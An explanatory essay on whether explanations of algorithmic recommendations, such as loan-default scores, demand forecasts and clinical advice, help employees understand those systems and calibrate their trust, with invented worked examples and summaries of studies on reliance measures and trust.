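# Employees and algorithmic recommendations: does understanding why a system recommends an action build trust?

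## What does it mean to understand a recommendation, and to trust it?

An algorithmic recommendation is an action that a computer program suggests based on data about a case, such as declining a loan, sending forty coats to a store, or interviewing a candidate. Some programs follow rules that a person wrote down. Many newer ones use machine learning to find which inputs went with which outcomes in past cases, and even their developers may be unable to trace how a program reached a particular result. Employees may also receive an explanation, which is information intended to show why the system recommends what it does. Explainable AI is the research field that produces these explanations. According to *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), the field rests on the hopeful assumption that explanations give people a working picture of what a system can do.

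Testing that assumption requires clear definitions of understanding and trust. An employee can feel that a system makes sense without being able to predict what it will recommend, and can follow its advice without trusting it.

### The user and the subject

Some employees, such as loan officers, nurses and stock planners, use recommendations about somebody or something else. Others are the subject of the recommendation, such as couriers who get their routes from an app or shop assistants who get their shifts and ratings from one. Langer and König's *Introducing a Multi-Stakeholder Perspective on Opacity, Transparency and Strategies to Reduce Opacity* distinguishes "users" of personnel software from "affected people", and notes that affected people usually have no choice about the system. Users need an explanation to help them decide whether to act on the output, while affected people want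 to know whether the decision was fair. Users can often override a recommendation, but affected people generally have to get someone else to change it, so contestability, the practical ability to dispute a decision and have it changed, matters for them. One person can hold both positions, such as a personnel manager who screens applicants by score and also receives a performance score of her own.

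Either of them may fail to understand a system for different reasons. Langer and König, following earlier work by Burrell, name the system's complexity, the reader's lack of background, and a deliberate choice by the vendor or employer to keep its workings secret. A better chart helps with complexity, but it does little for a reader who cannot interpret charts and nothing if the employer withholds it. An employer might do so because workers who knew the scoring rules could game them.

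### One loan, five explanations

In an invented example, an applicant who earns $42,000 a year asks to borrow $18,000. The lender's system estimates a 34% chance of default and recommends declining the loan because the lender's limit is 25%. The loan officer might see any of the following.

| Kind of explanation | What appears on the officer's screen |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Average applicant: 20%. Loan size relative to income: +11. Missed payment last year: +8. Fourteen months in current job: +3. Nine-year credit history: −6. Savings with the lender: −2. Estimate: 34%. |
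| Counterfactual explanation | For a loan of $13,000, with everything else unchanged, the system would have recommended approval. |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier borrowers with comparable figures, two of whom defaulted. |
| Description of the whole model | Across all applicants, loan size relative to income matters most, followed by missed payments, credit history, time in job and savings. |
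| Narrative explanation | "The amount is high for this applicant's income, and a recent missed payment adds to the risk. A long credit history only partly offsets this." |

Feature attribution splits the estimate into signed contributions that add up exactly: 20 + 11 + 8 + 3 − 6 − 2 = 34. SHAP, a widely used method for computing them, comes from game theory. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) describes it as treating the inputs as players in a cooperative game and crediting each with a fair share of the result, taken over all possible combinations of players. The officer learns which inputs raised or lowered this estimate, but not how they interact. The missed payment may add eight points only because the loan is so large, and might add little for someone who asked for less.

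Attributions also don't show what matters outside the model. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a credit model on a public set of 32,581 loan applications and computed attributions. A previous default ranked sixteenth of seventeen inputs in importance, but the lender's internal loan grade, which depends partly on previous defaults, ranked second. Past defaults added little in the last step of the calculation, but an officer who read the attributions literally would wrongly conclude that they barely affect the decision. Income raised the estimated risk for roughly half the applicants they examined and lowered it for the others, so the direction of its effect for one applicant is a poor guide to its effect for the next.

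With a counterfactual explanation, the officer can tell the applicant what change would have reversed the result. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, point out that readers may infer that the listed factor was the most important one, which a counterfactual does not establish. A counterfactual also does not guarantee that the same change will be enough in the future. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who sets out to meet the stated condition and assumes it will still hold once she is two years older, although a complex model may treat her new age differently.

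Similar past cases are the most familiar form of evidence for someone who has worked through many files, but *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) notes that they usually offer no direct insight into how the model reached its output. The officer has to guess which similarities mattered. A description of the whole model tells her what counts in general, but not which way, or how far, any input moved this estimate. Researchers call explanations of a single output local and descriptions of the whole model global, and much misreading comes from treating one as the other.

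Prose is the easiest to read, but it leaves out the magnitudes and adds another chance for error, because a language model typically writes the text from a list of attributions. Pratama and Tseng checked one such text against its source. The applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000, and the credit model estimated a 94% chance of default, mostly because of the loan's size. The text omitted the loan's size and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and business purpose, all of which lowered the risk according to the attributions. This single case, from a language model tiny by current standards, can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that a fluent rationale can reverse the evidence behind it without looking odd.

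### Readable models, and explanations added afterwards

All five explanations above accompany a model that the officer cannot inspect. The lender could instead use a model simple enough to read. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) describes the long tradition of such models in credit scoring, where scorecards sort each characteristic into bands, which makes the cards easier to understand and review. Suppose a card gives four points for a loan above 40% of yearly income, three for a missed payment in the past year, one for under two years in the job and minus two for a credit history longer than eight years. A total of five or more means decline. The applicant scores 4 + 3 + 1 − 2 = 6. The officer can work out for herself that a loan of $16,000, at 38% of income, would lower the score to 2. She can also see that the card leaves out some information, such as the permanent contract the applicant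 signed last week.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that consequential decisions should rest on readable models. She reasons that an explanation added afterwards to an opaque model cannot match it perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reader does not know which ones. Rudin also holds that on structured data with meaningful inputs, readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones, or nearly so. However, when Pratama and Tseng tested models on 6,517 credit applications, logistic regression missed more defaults than their complex model and wrongly flagged 570 good borrowers, compared with 40. Logistic regression was the only simple model they tried, so it is unclear how much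 of that gap a better readable model, such as a scorecard or rule list, would close.

Whether a model is readable also depends on the reader. *Sibyl* (2021), a study of staff who screen child-welfare referrals, found that even simple models could confuse them, often because an input had no clear connection to risk. The screeners cared less about how the model made its calculations than about learning something true about the child in the referral.

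Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Because it concerns the model and not the world, a perfectly faithful explanation can accompany a terrible recommendation, and may expose what is wrong with it. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) gives an older definition, in which fidelity is how closely the explaining model reproduces the outputs of the opaque one. Rudin's counterexample is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the data, a second model could reproduce many of its predictions using race, and would then "explain" them by an input the original never used.

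Measuring fidelity is harder than defining it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare several tests in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. One keeps only the factors that an explanation names and checks whether the output stays the same; another removes those factors and checks whether the output changes. Suppose the loan's size and the missed payment would each be enough for a refusal. An explanation that names only the size passes the first test, because size alone still produces a refusal, but fails the second, because the missed payment produces one without it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, and conclude that the choice of test has to depend on the explanation's purpose.

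The methods can also explain the same model differently. When Pratama and Tseng ran SHAP and another method, LIME, on the same credit model, eight factors appeared in both top tens, but the factor LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. This is a practical concern for loan officers because US lenders that refuse credit must give the applicant the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues read the rules as requiring those reasons to reflect the real basis of the model's decision.

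### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of this research builds on an account of trust from the study of autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. For an employee, that means being willing to depend on the system when something is at stake. Reliance, by contrast, is the behaviour of acting on the recommendation.

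People who trust a system are more likely to rely on it, but other factors also affect reliance. Lee and See list workload, time pressure, the effort of using the system and confidence in one's own skill among them. A loan officer with sixty files to clear may accept every recommendation from a system she distrusts, while a colleague who trusts the same system may override it because he has met the applicant. A survey would measure her distrust and a log file would record her compliance, but neither would show whether the lender now makes better loans. Stated trust, reliance and improvement in decisions are separate outcomes, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

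Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Trust also needs to match the system's accuracy on each kind of case. If a system is right about 95 of every 100 salaried applicants and 65 of every 100 self-employed ones, an officer whose trust matches its overall accuracy will rely on it too little for salaried applicants and too much for self-employed ones. Appropriate reliance, the behavioural counterpart of calibrated trust, means following recommendations that are right and departing from those that are wrong. Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Researchers can measure either only once they know which recommendations were right.

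Lee and See base trust in a system on its performance (how well it has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). Explanations mostly supply information about process. An employee could therefore have good reason to trust a system from its track record alone, without knowing how it works, much as people trust a lift. Lee and See think trust matters most where complexity makes complete understanding impractical, which makes it partly a substitute for understanding. They advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." By that standard, an explanation that lowers an employee's trust by revealing a flaw is a success.

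Algorithm aversion is a recurring term in the literature for one way reliance goes wrong. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* defines it as the conscious or unconscious reluctance of decision-makers to accept algorithmic recommendations. Lee and See cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. They also cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid that performed equally well. Reluctance does harm only where the advice is better than the person's own judgement, so a high rate of overrides does not by itself show harmful aversion.

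*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes the opposite tendency, automation bias, as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned. Inattention contributes as much as believing the system too readily. In studies that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to watch an automated system caught almost all its failures, while people with other duties, including experienced pilots, missed many. Most office work is similar to the latter case, because employees have other duties besides monitoring a system.

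### Interpretive literacy

To use an explanation to calibrate their trust, employees need to be able to read it together with the recommendation and tell what the system used, what it left out, and how far they can rely on the output. This ability can be called interpretive literacy, though that is not a settled term. It is narrower than AI literacy, the general knowledge of how such systems work, and it requires no programming. Like AI literacy, it does not necessarily make people more trusting. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) cites research in which AI literacy lowered trust in medical AI, because people who knew more were more aware of the risks.

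Readers most easily miss what the system left out. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, which does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to factor that in themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing from the score.

Xuan and colleagues tested whether people can tell what an explanation settles from what it leaves open. They showed 200 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, explanations of a disease-risk model. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". On the settled question, 68% answered correctly with a chart of the most important inputs, but only 53% did with counterfactuals. On the open question, where the right answer was always "cannot infer", counterfactuals did best, but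 only 39% answered correctly, barely more than the one in three expected from guessing. Participants who read too much into the explanations also tended to be more confident than those who saw the limits. The models were simple and the explanations described them exactly, so inaccurate explanations cannot account for the errors. The participants were members of the public, and employees judging cases in their own trade might do better.

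Psychologists call the gap between feeling that one understands something and being able to show it the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik and colleagues tested for it by showing 107 online participants a table of loan requests with predicted default risks, then adding SHAP contributions as red and blue shading. Average self-rated understanding rose from 4.33 to 4.75 on a seven-point scale. Participants then answered eight questions that asked them to predict the model's output for new requests. They averaged 2.66 correct answers, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After they saw their results, their average self-rating fell to 3.64, lower than before they had seen any explanation. Forty people who did the task with a moderator present, and took far longer, averaged 2.85 correct answers.

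So the explanations taught participants something, but much less than they believed while reading them. People can also learn more than they realize. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports work in which showing people a model's inner workings improved their measured understanding but left their sense of understanding unchanged. Asking employees whether an explanation was clear therefore measures how clear it felt, which can differ from how well they understood it.

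Predicting a system's recommendations is still a modest test of understanding. A loan officer might predict every recommendation without knowing which ones are wrong. To correct the system, she needs information to check its recommendations against, such as a record of how earlier borrowers repaid or a fact about the applicant that the system never received.

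## How can one tell whether an employee's trust is warranted?

To judge whether a loan officer's trust in a system is warranted, researchers ask her how much she trusts it, record what she does with its recommendations, or check whether her decisions were right. The same explanation can seem successful on one of these measures and useless or harmful on another.

### Asking people

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 to 7, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", and the average is their trust score. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) tested the scale on 270 people, who each read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a diagnostic app that performed either well or badly. Scores were much higher for systems that performed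 well. A statistical model that included the scores explained over 70% of the variation in people's intention to use the system.

Those people had only read about a system, and it is easier to intend to follow advice than to follow it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's questionnaire answers with what they did when an AI advised them. The answers explained 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's advice.

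People can also adjust how much they depend on a system without their stated trust changing. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave two groups an aid for identifying colours. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People's dependence on the aid followed its reliability, but the two groups' stated trust did not differ, so a survey alone would have missed this sensible adjustment.

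A survey can also show that trust rose without showing whether it should have, because there is no standard for judging whether a trust score of 5.2 out of 7 is too high for a system that is right 80% of the time. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025) found that the scale measures trust and distrust as two separate things, so a middling average may come from an employee who is indifferent or from one who is both confident and wary.

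### Counting agreement

In another invented example, a loan officer makes a first decision on 100 applications, sees the system's recommendation for each, and then makes a final decision to approve or decline. Her first decision and the system's recommendation are both right in 58 cases. Only the system is right in 22, only the officer in 12, and neither in 8. She would therefore get 70 right alone, and the system would get 80. They disagree in 34 cases, and if she chose the right answer in all of them, she would get 58 + 22 + 12 = 92 right.

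The table shows what she might do without an explanation, with one that is merely persuasive, and with one that exposes the system's errors.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Explanation that exposes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the system's answer when only the system is right (22 cases) | 11 | 15 | 18 |
| Keeps her own answer when only she is right (12 cases) | 9 | 5 | 11 |
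| Accepts the system's answer in disputed cases (34 cases) | 14 | 22 | 19 |
| Final decision matches the recommendation (100 cases) | 80 | 88 | 85 |
| Final decision is right (100 cases) | 78 | 78 | 87 |

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the recommendation, and the override rate is the remainder. A firm can calculate both from a log file. Here the persuasive explanation raises agreement from 80% to 88%, and acceptance in disputed cases from 14 to 22 of 34. This would please a manager who wanted staff to use the system, but the officer gets no more decisions right, having corrected four mistakes and made four new ones. The lender would have done better, with 80 right, by always following the system. The explanation that exposes errors produces less agreement than the persuasive one but nine more right decisions.

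Agreement also exaggerates the system's influence. In 66 of the 80 matches without an explanation, the officer had already reached the same answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes a narrower measure called the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which people change to the system's answer. This excludes cases where people already agreed with the system, but it does not show whether they were right to switch.

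Counting right decisions is an imperfect test of whether employees' trust is warranted, because the total can rise without anyone becoming better at spotting errors. If most of the advice is right, following more of it is enough to raise the total. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations increased the share of appropriate responses to AI advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and participants corrected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

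### Measuring how far an estimate moves

When a recommendation is a quantity, an employee can go part of the way towards it. Weight on advice measures how far:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a stock planner expects a store to sell 40 coats, the system recommends 60, and she orders 45. Her weight on the advice is (45 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. If the advice equals her first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so the case is excluded.

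*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. They respond to signs of quality, but still give a seemingly poor adviser two-thirds of the weight they give a seemingly good one.

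Whether 0.25 is too little depends on who forecasts better. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (2015) explains that averaging the two estimates, a weight of 0.5, is correct when the person and the adviser are equally competent. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess high or low, the best weight on the adviser's estimate is the person's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. If the planner is typically off by 10 coats and the system by 5, the best weight is 100 ÷ (100 + 25) = 0.8, which gives an order of 56.

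That weight is best on average but can be wrong for a particular store. If the planner knows that the store will close for a week, she should move less than usual toward the recommendation. Giving advice the same weight regardless of what one knows is called naive advice weighting. Different behavior can also produce the same average weight. A planner with an average of 0.4 may move 40% of the way every time, or may adopt four recommendations in ten and ignore the other six. In the second case, the average is the same whether she picks out the good recommendations or chooses at random.

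### Two rates for disputed cases

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) propose two separate scores for cases where a person's first answer differs from the system's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Both scores exclude cases where the person and the system agreed from the start, because it is impossible to tell from them whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgment.

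Without an explanation, the loan officer's AI reliance is 11 of 22, or 50%, and her self-reliance is 9 of 12, or 75%. The persuasive explanation raises her AI reliance to 68% but lowers her self-reliance to 42%. The explanation that exposes errors improves both, to 82% and 92%.

The rates of self-reliance and AI reliance are each misleading alone. An officer who never changes her mind has perfect self-reliance but no AI reliance. She shows discernment if she accepts right advice more often than wrong advice. In disputed cases without an explanation, the officer accepts 50% of the right advice and 25% of the wrong advice. With the persuasive explanation, she accepts 68% and 58%, so the gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to 10 and she is worse at distinguishing right advice from wrong.

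Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) provide the same comparison for professionals in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of skin lesion images as benign or malignant, before and after seeing AI advice. When the dermatologists were wrong and the system was right, they switched in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the system was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%).

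The dermatologists rejected wrong advice 86% of the time, but they rejected right advice slightly more often, so the 86% doesn't show good judgement. They mostly kept their first answer. The advice corrected 139 decisions and spoiled 82, raising accuracy by about one percentage point, because the system was right in most cases where it disagreed with them. On the study's overall measure of reliance, the dermatologists did respond slightly more strongly to right advice than to wrong advice.

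In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. About half saw only the system's recommendation, and the rest also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted. Highlighting raised AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, but that difference could easily be chance. Stated trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so the change would not have shown up in a questionnaire about trust. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the explanations did more than make people accept more recommendations, since self-reliance would then have fallen significantly. That is plausible, but the rise in AI reliance was only borderline statistically significant, and a modest fall in self-reliance could go undetected in a sample of this size.

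The two rates also leave out how common each kind of case is. The persuasive explanation raises the loan officer's AI reliance by 18 points (four cases out of 22) and lowers her self-reliance by 33 points (four cases out of 12), so the effects cancel. In the hotel experiment, the researchers chose reviews so that the system was wrong on half of them, although it was normally right on 86%. This gave them enough errors to study, but the accuracy people reached there is a poor guide to their accuracy in ordinary use.

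### Comparing people with the best use of the information

Judging reliance by how each case turned out can give contradictory results. The usual definition of over-reliance includes cases where the employee would have made the same mistake unaided. With the persuasive explanation, the loan officer makes 22 errors, of which 15 count as over-reliance and seven as under-reliance. In seven of the 15, she gave up a right answer for the system's wrong one, and in the other eight, both were wrong from the start. She appears to rely on the system too much, yet she would have made fewer errors by accepting every recommendation.

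Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to the same contradiction in published experiments. The usual definition relies on hindsight. If a system is right nine times in ten on a certain kind of file, and the officer is right less often, following the system is sensible even in the case it gets wrong.

Their alternative is to compare the employee with an ideal decision-maker who sees the file, the employee's first answer and the system's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right on such a file, and chooses the one more likely to be right. The ideal decision-maker's expected score is the benchmark. The baseline is the score from always following the system or from never following it, whichever is higher. In the example, the baseline is 80 and the benchmark is at most 92, so combining the officer and the system can produce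 at most 12 more right decisions.

The officer's shortfall has two parts. Without an explanation, she accepts the system's answer in 14 disputed cases. An ideal decision-maker who had to accept it in exactly 14 disputed cases would choose only cases where the system is right, and would make 58 + 14 + 12 = 84 correct decisions. The difference of eight between 92 and 84 is the officer's reliance loss, which comes from relying on the system too little. The difference of six between 84 and her actual 78 is her discrimination loss, which comes from accepting the system's answer in the wrong cases.

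| | Best score with as many acceptances | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 84 | 78 | 8 | 6 |
| Persuasive explanation | 92 | 78 | 0 | 14 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 89 | 87 | 3 | 2 |

With the persuasive explanation, the employee accepts the recommendation in 22 of 34 disputes, exactly the ideal amount of reliance, but gains nothing. Guo and colleagues also calculate losses in payoffs, so a lender could count a default as more costly than turning away a good customer. A plain count of right decisions weights the two errors equally.

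Separating how much advice people accept from which advice they accept can change what one would do about a disappointing result. Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test, and suspected that explanations had not helped because people relied on the AI too much. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people did accept too much advice, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. Telling people to be more sceptical in general would therefore have helped little, because they needed to know where the AI tended to fail. In a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was much better than the participants. Even ideal use of both barely beat the AI alone, so no explanation could have made much difference.

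However, the benchmark is hard to determine. A score of 92 assumes that something in the files distinguishes the 22 disputes in which the system is right from the 12 in which the officer is right. If the disputes all look alike, an officer can do no better than accept the system's answer every time and score 80. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a range. The upper figure treats every outcome as predictable, and the lower one groups similar cases and uses only the patterns that hold across each group. Their ideal decision-maker must also choose either the officer's answer or the system's, so the method doesn't count the benefit of an explanation that leads an officer to notice that both are wrong.

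In their follow-up, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Wu and colleagues looked at which information people leave unused when judging whether videos are genuine or AI-manipulated. Of the seven features they examined, a flickering face was the one whose information people used least fully and the AI used most fully. Seeing the AI's prediction only partly closed the gap. An explanation that drew attention to the flicker might have helped more than the prediction did.

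### The missing first judgement

Weight on advice, the two rates of Schemmer and colleagues, and the split between reliance and discrimination all require knowing what the employee would have decided without the advice. Experimenters usually have people record a decision before they see the system's, as in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Few workplaces do this. A loan officer typically opens a file with the recommendation already on it, and if she accepts it, nobody can tell from the log whether she agreed with it or simply deferred to it.

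Asking for a first judgement may also change the behaviour under study. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the right amount of reliance than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start, but they were slightly worse at telling when to follow it. Reliance measured this way may therefore seem closer to the right amount than it would be in an office where the recommendation comes first. Most participants in this literature are also crowd-workers, who do short online tasks for pay and have neither an officer's experience nor her sixty files to clear.

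A firm could hide the recommendation on a random sample of files until the officer has entered her own decision. It would still need to find out whether the officer or the system was right, but in lending, only applicants who get a loan can go on to repay or default. The lender can therefore count the bad loans that its officers approved on the system's advice, but not the good ones they turned down.

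## Do employees say they trust a system more when it explains itself?

On average people do, but only slightly, and results differ widely between studies. The broadest evidence comes from *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier research. From 1,305 search results, Atf and Lewis kept the 90 studies that met their standards and reported the statistics they needed. The pooled correlation was 0.196, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it shows that just under 4% of the variation in trust is associated with explainability. Atf and Lewis call the relationship moderate in their abstract, but by the thresholds in their results section, any correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 is weak.

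The results also vary a lot from study to study. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of this variation comes from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Based on their figures, the true correlation in another study of this kind would probably fall between 0 and 0.4. This means that explanation and trust are almost unrelated in some settings, while in others the relationship is about twice as strong as the average.

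Differences in what the studies measured may account for some of this. Forty studies presented explanations in interactive dashboards, 25 in prose, and most of the rest in charts. The systems ranged from decision trees to deep neural networks. Sixty studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation, so the pooled figure mostly reflects what people say about a system.

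A correlation between how understandable employees say a system is and how much they say they trust it does not show that explaining the system builds trust. A loan officer who already trusts a system may rate its explanations more kindly. Accuracy could also produce the correlation, since sensible recommendations are easier both to understand and to trust. Only an experiment that gives explanations to some people and withholds them from others can rule out these possibilities. Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability bolsters trust, but their single pooled figure does not separate experiments from surveys.

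Some experiments find that explanations raise trust scores. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of a program that suggests which settings to try next during trial and error. Total scores on a trust questionnaire rose from baseline whether the explanation used rules, a picture or ordinary language. However, people who rate a system before and after an explanation may guess which answer the researchers hope for.

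Studies disagree on whether counterfactual explanations raise trust. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) cites two studies in which they did and two in which they did not. Its own experiment measured reliance, which increased significantly only when the counterfactuals gave a range of values instead of a single value. That effect disappeared when participants could not see some of the key inputs.

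### Clinicians and teachers

Most evidence from people judging cases in their own profession comes from medicine, although one experiment recruited 410 HR managers. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five reported that explanations increased trust, two found that they could increase or decrease it depending on the explanation, and three found no effect or reached no conclusion.

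Five of the ten studies had positive results, but this support is weaker than it sounds because Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in every study. One of the ten had two participants, and one of the five with positive results did not report how many clinicians took part. Some of the positive results also come from asking clinicians directly about explanations. In a study of pathologists, 70% agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed. Liu and colleagues surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it, which is again a correlation. Gaube and colleagues tested the effect more directly by showing 223 physicians X-rays with and without explanatory annotations, and found little or no effect on trust.

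The review also helps explain why an explanation might fail to build trust. Naiseh and colleagues interviewed physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs. Some skipped the explanations because they were slow to read, complicated or redundant, and others looked to them to confirm what they already thought. In a second study by the same team, 41 practitioners found explanations that used similar past cases or counterfactuals easier to understand than other kinds, but these did not make them think the system was more competent. Several said they would be reluctant to use the tool at all because its reasoning took so much effort to follow.

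Explanations increased clinicians' trust most when they were clear, concise and relevant to clinical practice. Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for teachers who get recommendations from educational software. In *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance*, they propose and test a model that links teachers' trust to how understandable the system is. They emphasise domain-specific explanations, which use the concepts of the reader's own field. For example, a physics teacher might learn more from reading that a pupil keeps confusing mass with weight than from a list of numbers showing how much each factor contributed to the recommendation. She could also check the claim against the pupil's work, so any trust she gained would be based on evidence. The child-welfare screeners in *Sibyl* wanted similar domain-specific explanations.

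### Trust without understanding

An explanation can raise trust even when it contains no information. The loan officer's screen might say, "The system recommends declining this application because its analysis indicates that it should be declined," which only restates the recommendation. Social psychologists have found that people are more willing to grant a request that comes with a justification, even an empty one, and Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested whether the same applies to software. In their small laboratory study of a nutrition recommender, participants trusted the system about as much with empty explanations as with real ones.

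There is little evidence on this point. Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, compared real explanations, empty ones and none among 37 adolescents using a platform that recommends mathematics exercises. Real explanations raised initial trust on a measure that included competence, benevolence and integrity. But with only 37 pupils in three groups, only a large difference between real and empty explanations would have been detectable. A firm that wants to know whether the content of its explanations builds trust would need to compare all three conditions with more people, because comparing real explanations only with none cannot show whether trust rose because of what the explanations said or because there was an explanation at all.

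Real explanations can also build trust through the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a system better than they do. Chromik and colleagues found this illusion among people who had seen feature attributions. Someone who feels she understands a system may trust it more, even if she can't predict what it will recommend.

Stated trust seems to closely follow the feeling of understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants looked at charts explaining an AI's decisions, with and without text from a language model. The text raised their ratings of understanding, and raised trust by 0.255 on the study's scale. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, the rise in perceived understanding accounted for 0.239 of the increase in trust. The remaining 0.016 was statistically indistinguishable from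 zero.

That does not show that people trusted the AI more because they understood it. The analysis used people's own ratings of their understanding, and someone who liked the text may have rated both their understanding and their trust higher. If trust depends on feeling that you understand, a fluent explanation that misdescribes the model, like the credit rationale that Pratama and Tseng checked, could raise trust as much as an accurate one.

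### When the method looks too simple

Understanding how an algorithm works can lower people's opinion of its advice. In *Keep It Mystic?*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues gave people a forecasting task with advice from a simple but optimal algorithm, and told some of them how the algorithm worked. Those who got the explanation understood the procedure better, but they valued the advice less, used it less and made worse forecasts.

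In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (2021), the same researchers, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, tested whether this depended on how complex the algorithm was. They had 509 online participants forecast demand for ten products from charts of the previous ten periods, then showed everyone the same algorithm-generated forecasts and let them revise their own. One group learned nothing about the method. Another learned that the algorithm averaged demand over the last ten periods. A third read an explanation of a neural network, a much more complex model, including the calculations needed to reproduce its forecasts.

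| | No explanation | Simple average, explained | Neural network, explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Average weight on advice | 49% | 36% | 56% |
| Average error of final forecast (units) | 111 | 135 | 107 |

The group that felt it understood the algorithm's method best relied on the algorithm least, and that group's forecasts were 21% further off than those of the group given no explanation. The algorithm's average error was 66 units, so all three groups would have been more accurate if they had just used its forecasts.

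Participants' opinions of the algorithm help explain the result. Haubitz and colleagues asked the two groups that had received explanations whether the algorithm was complex enough for the task. Among people who thought it too simple, the weight they gave its advice fell by about 15 percentage points for each step down a seven-point scale. Thinking it too complex made no measurable difference.

In the published version, *The risk of algorithm transparency*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) call this pattern a plateau curve. In a second experiment, they told participants from the start that demand fluctuated around a constant level. That made an average an obviously sensible method, and explaining it no longer reduced the weight people gave it. The method had put people off earlier because it seemed too simple for the task.

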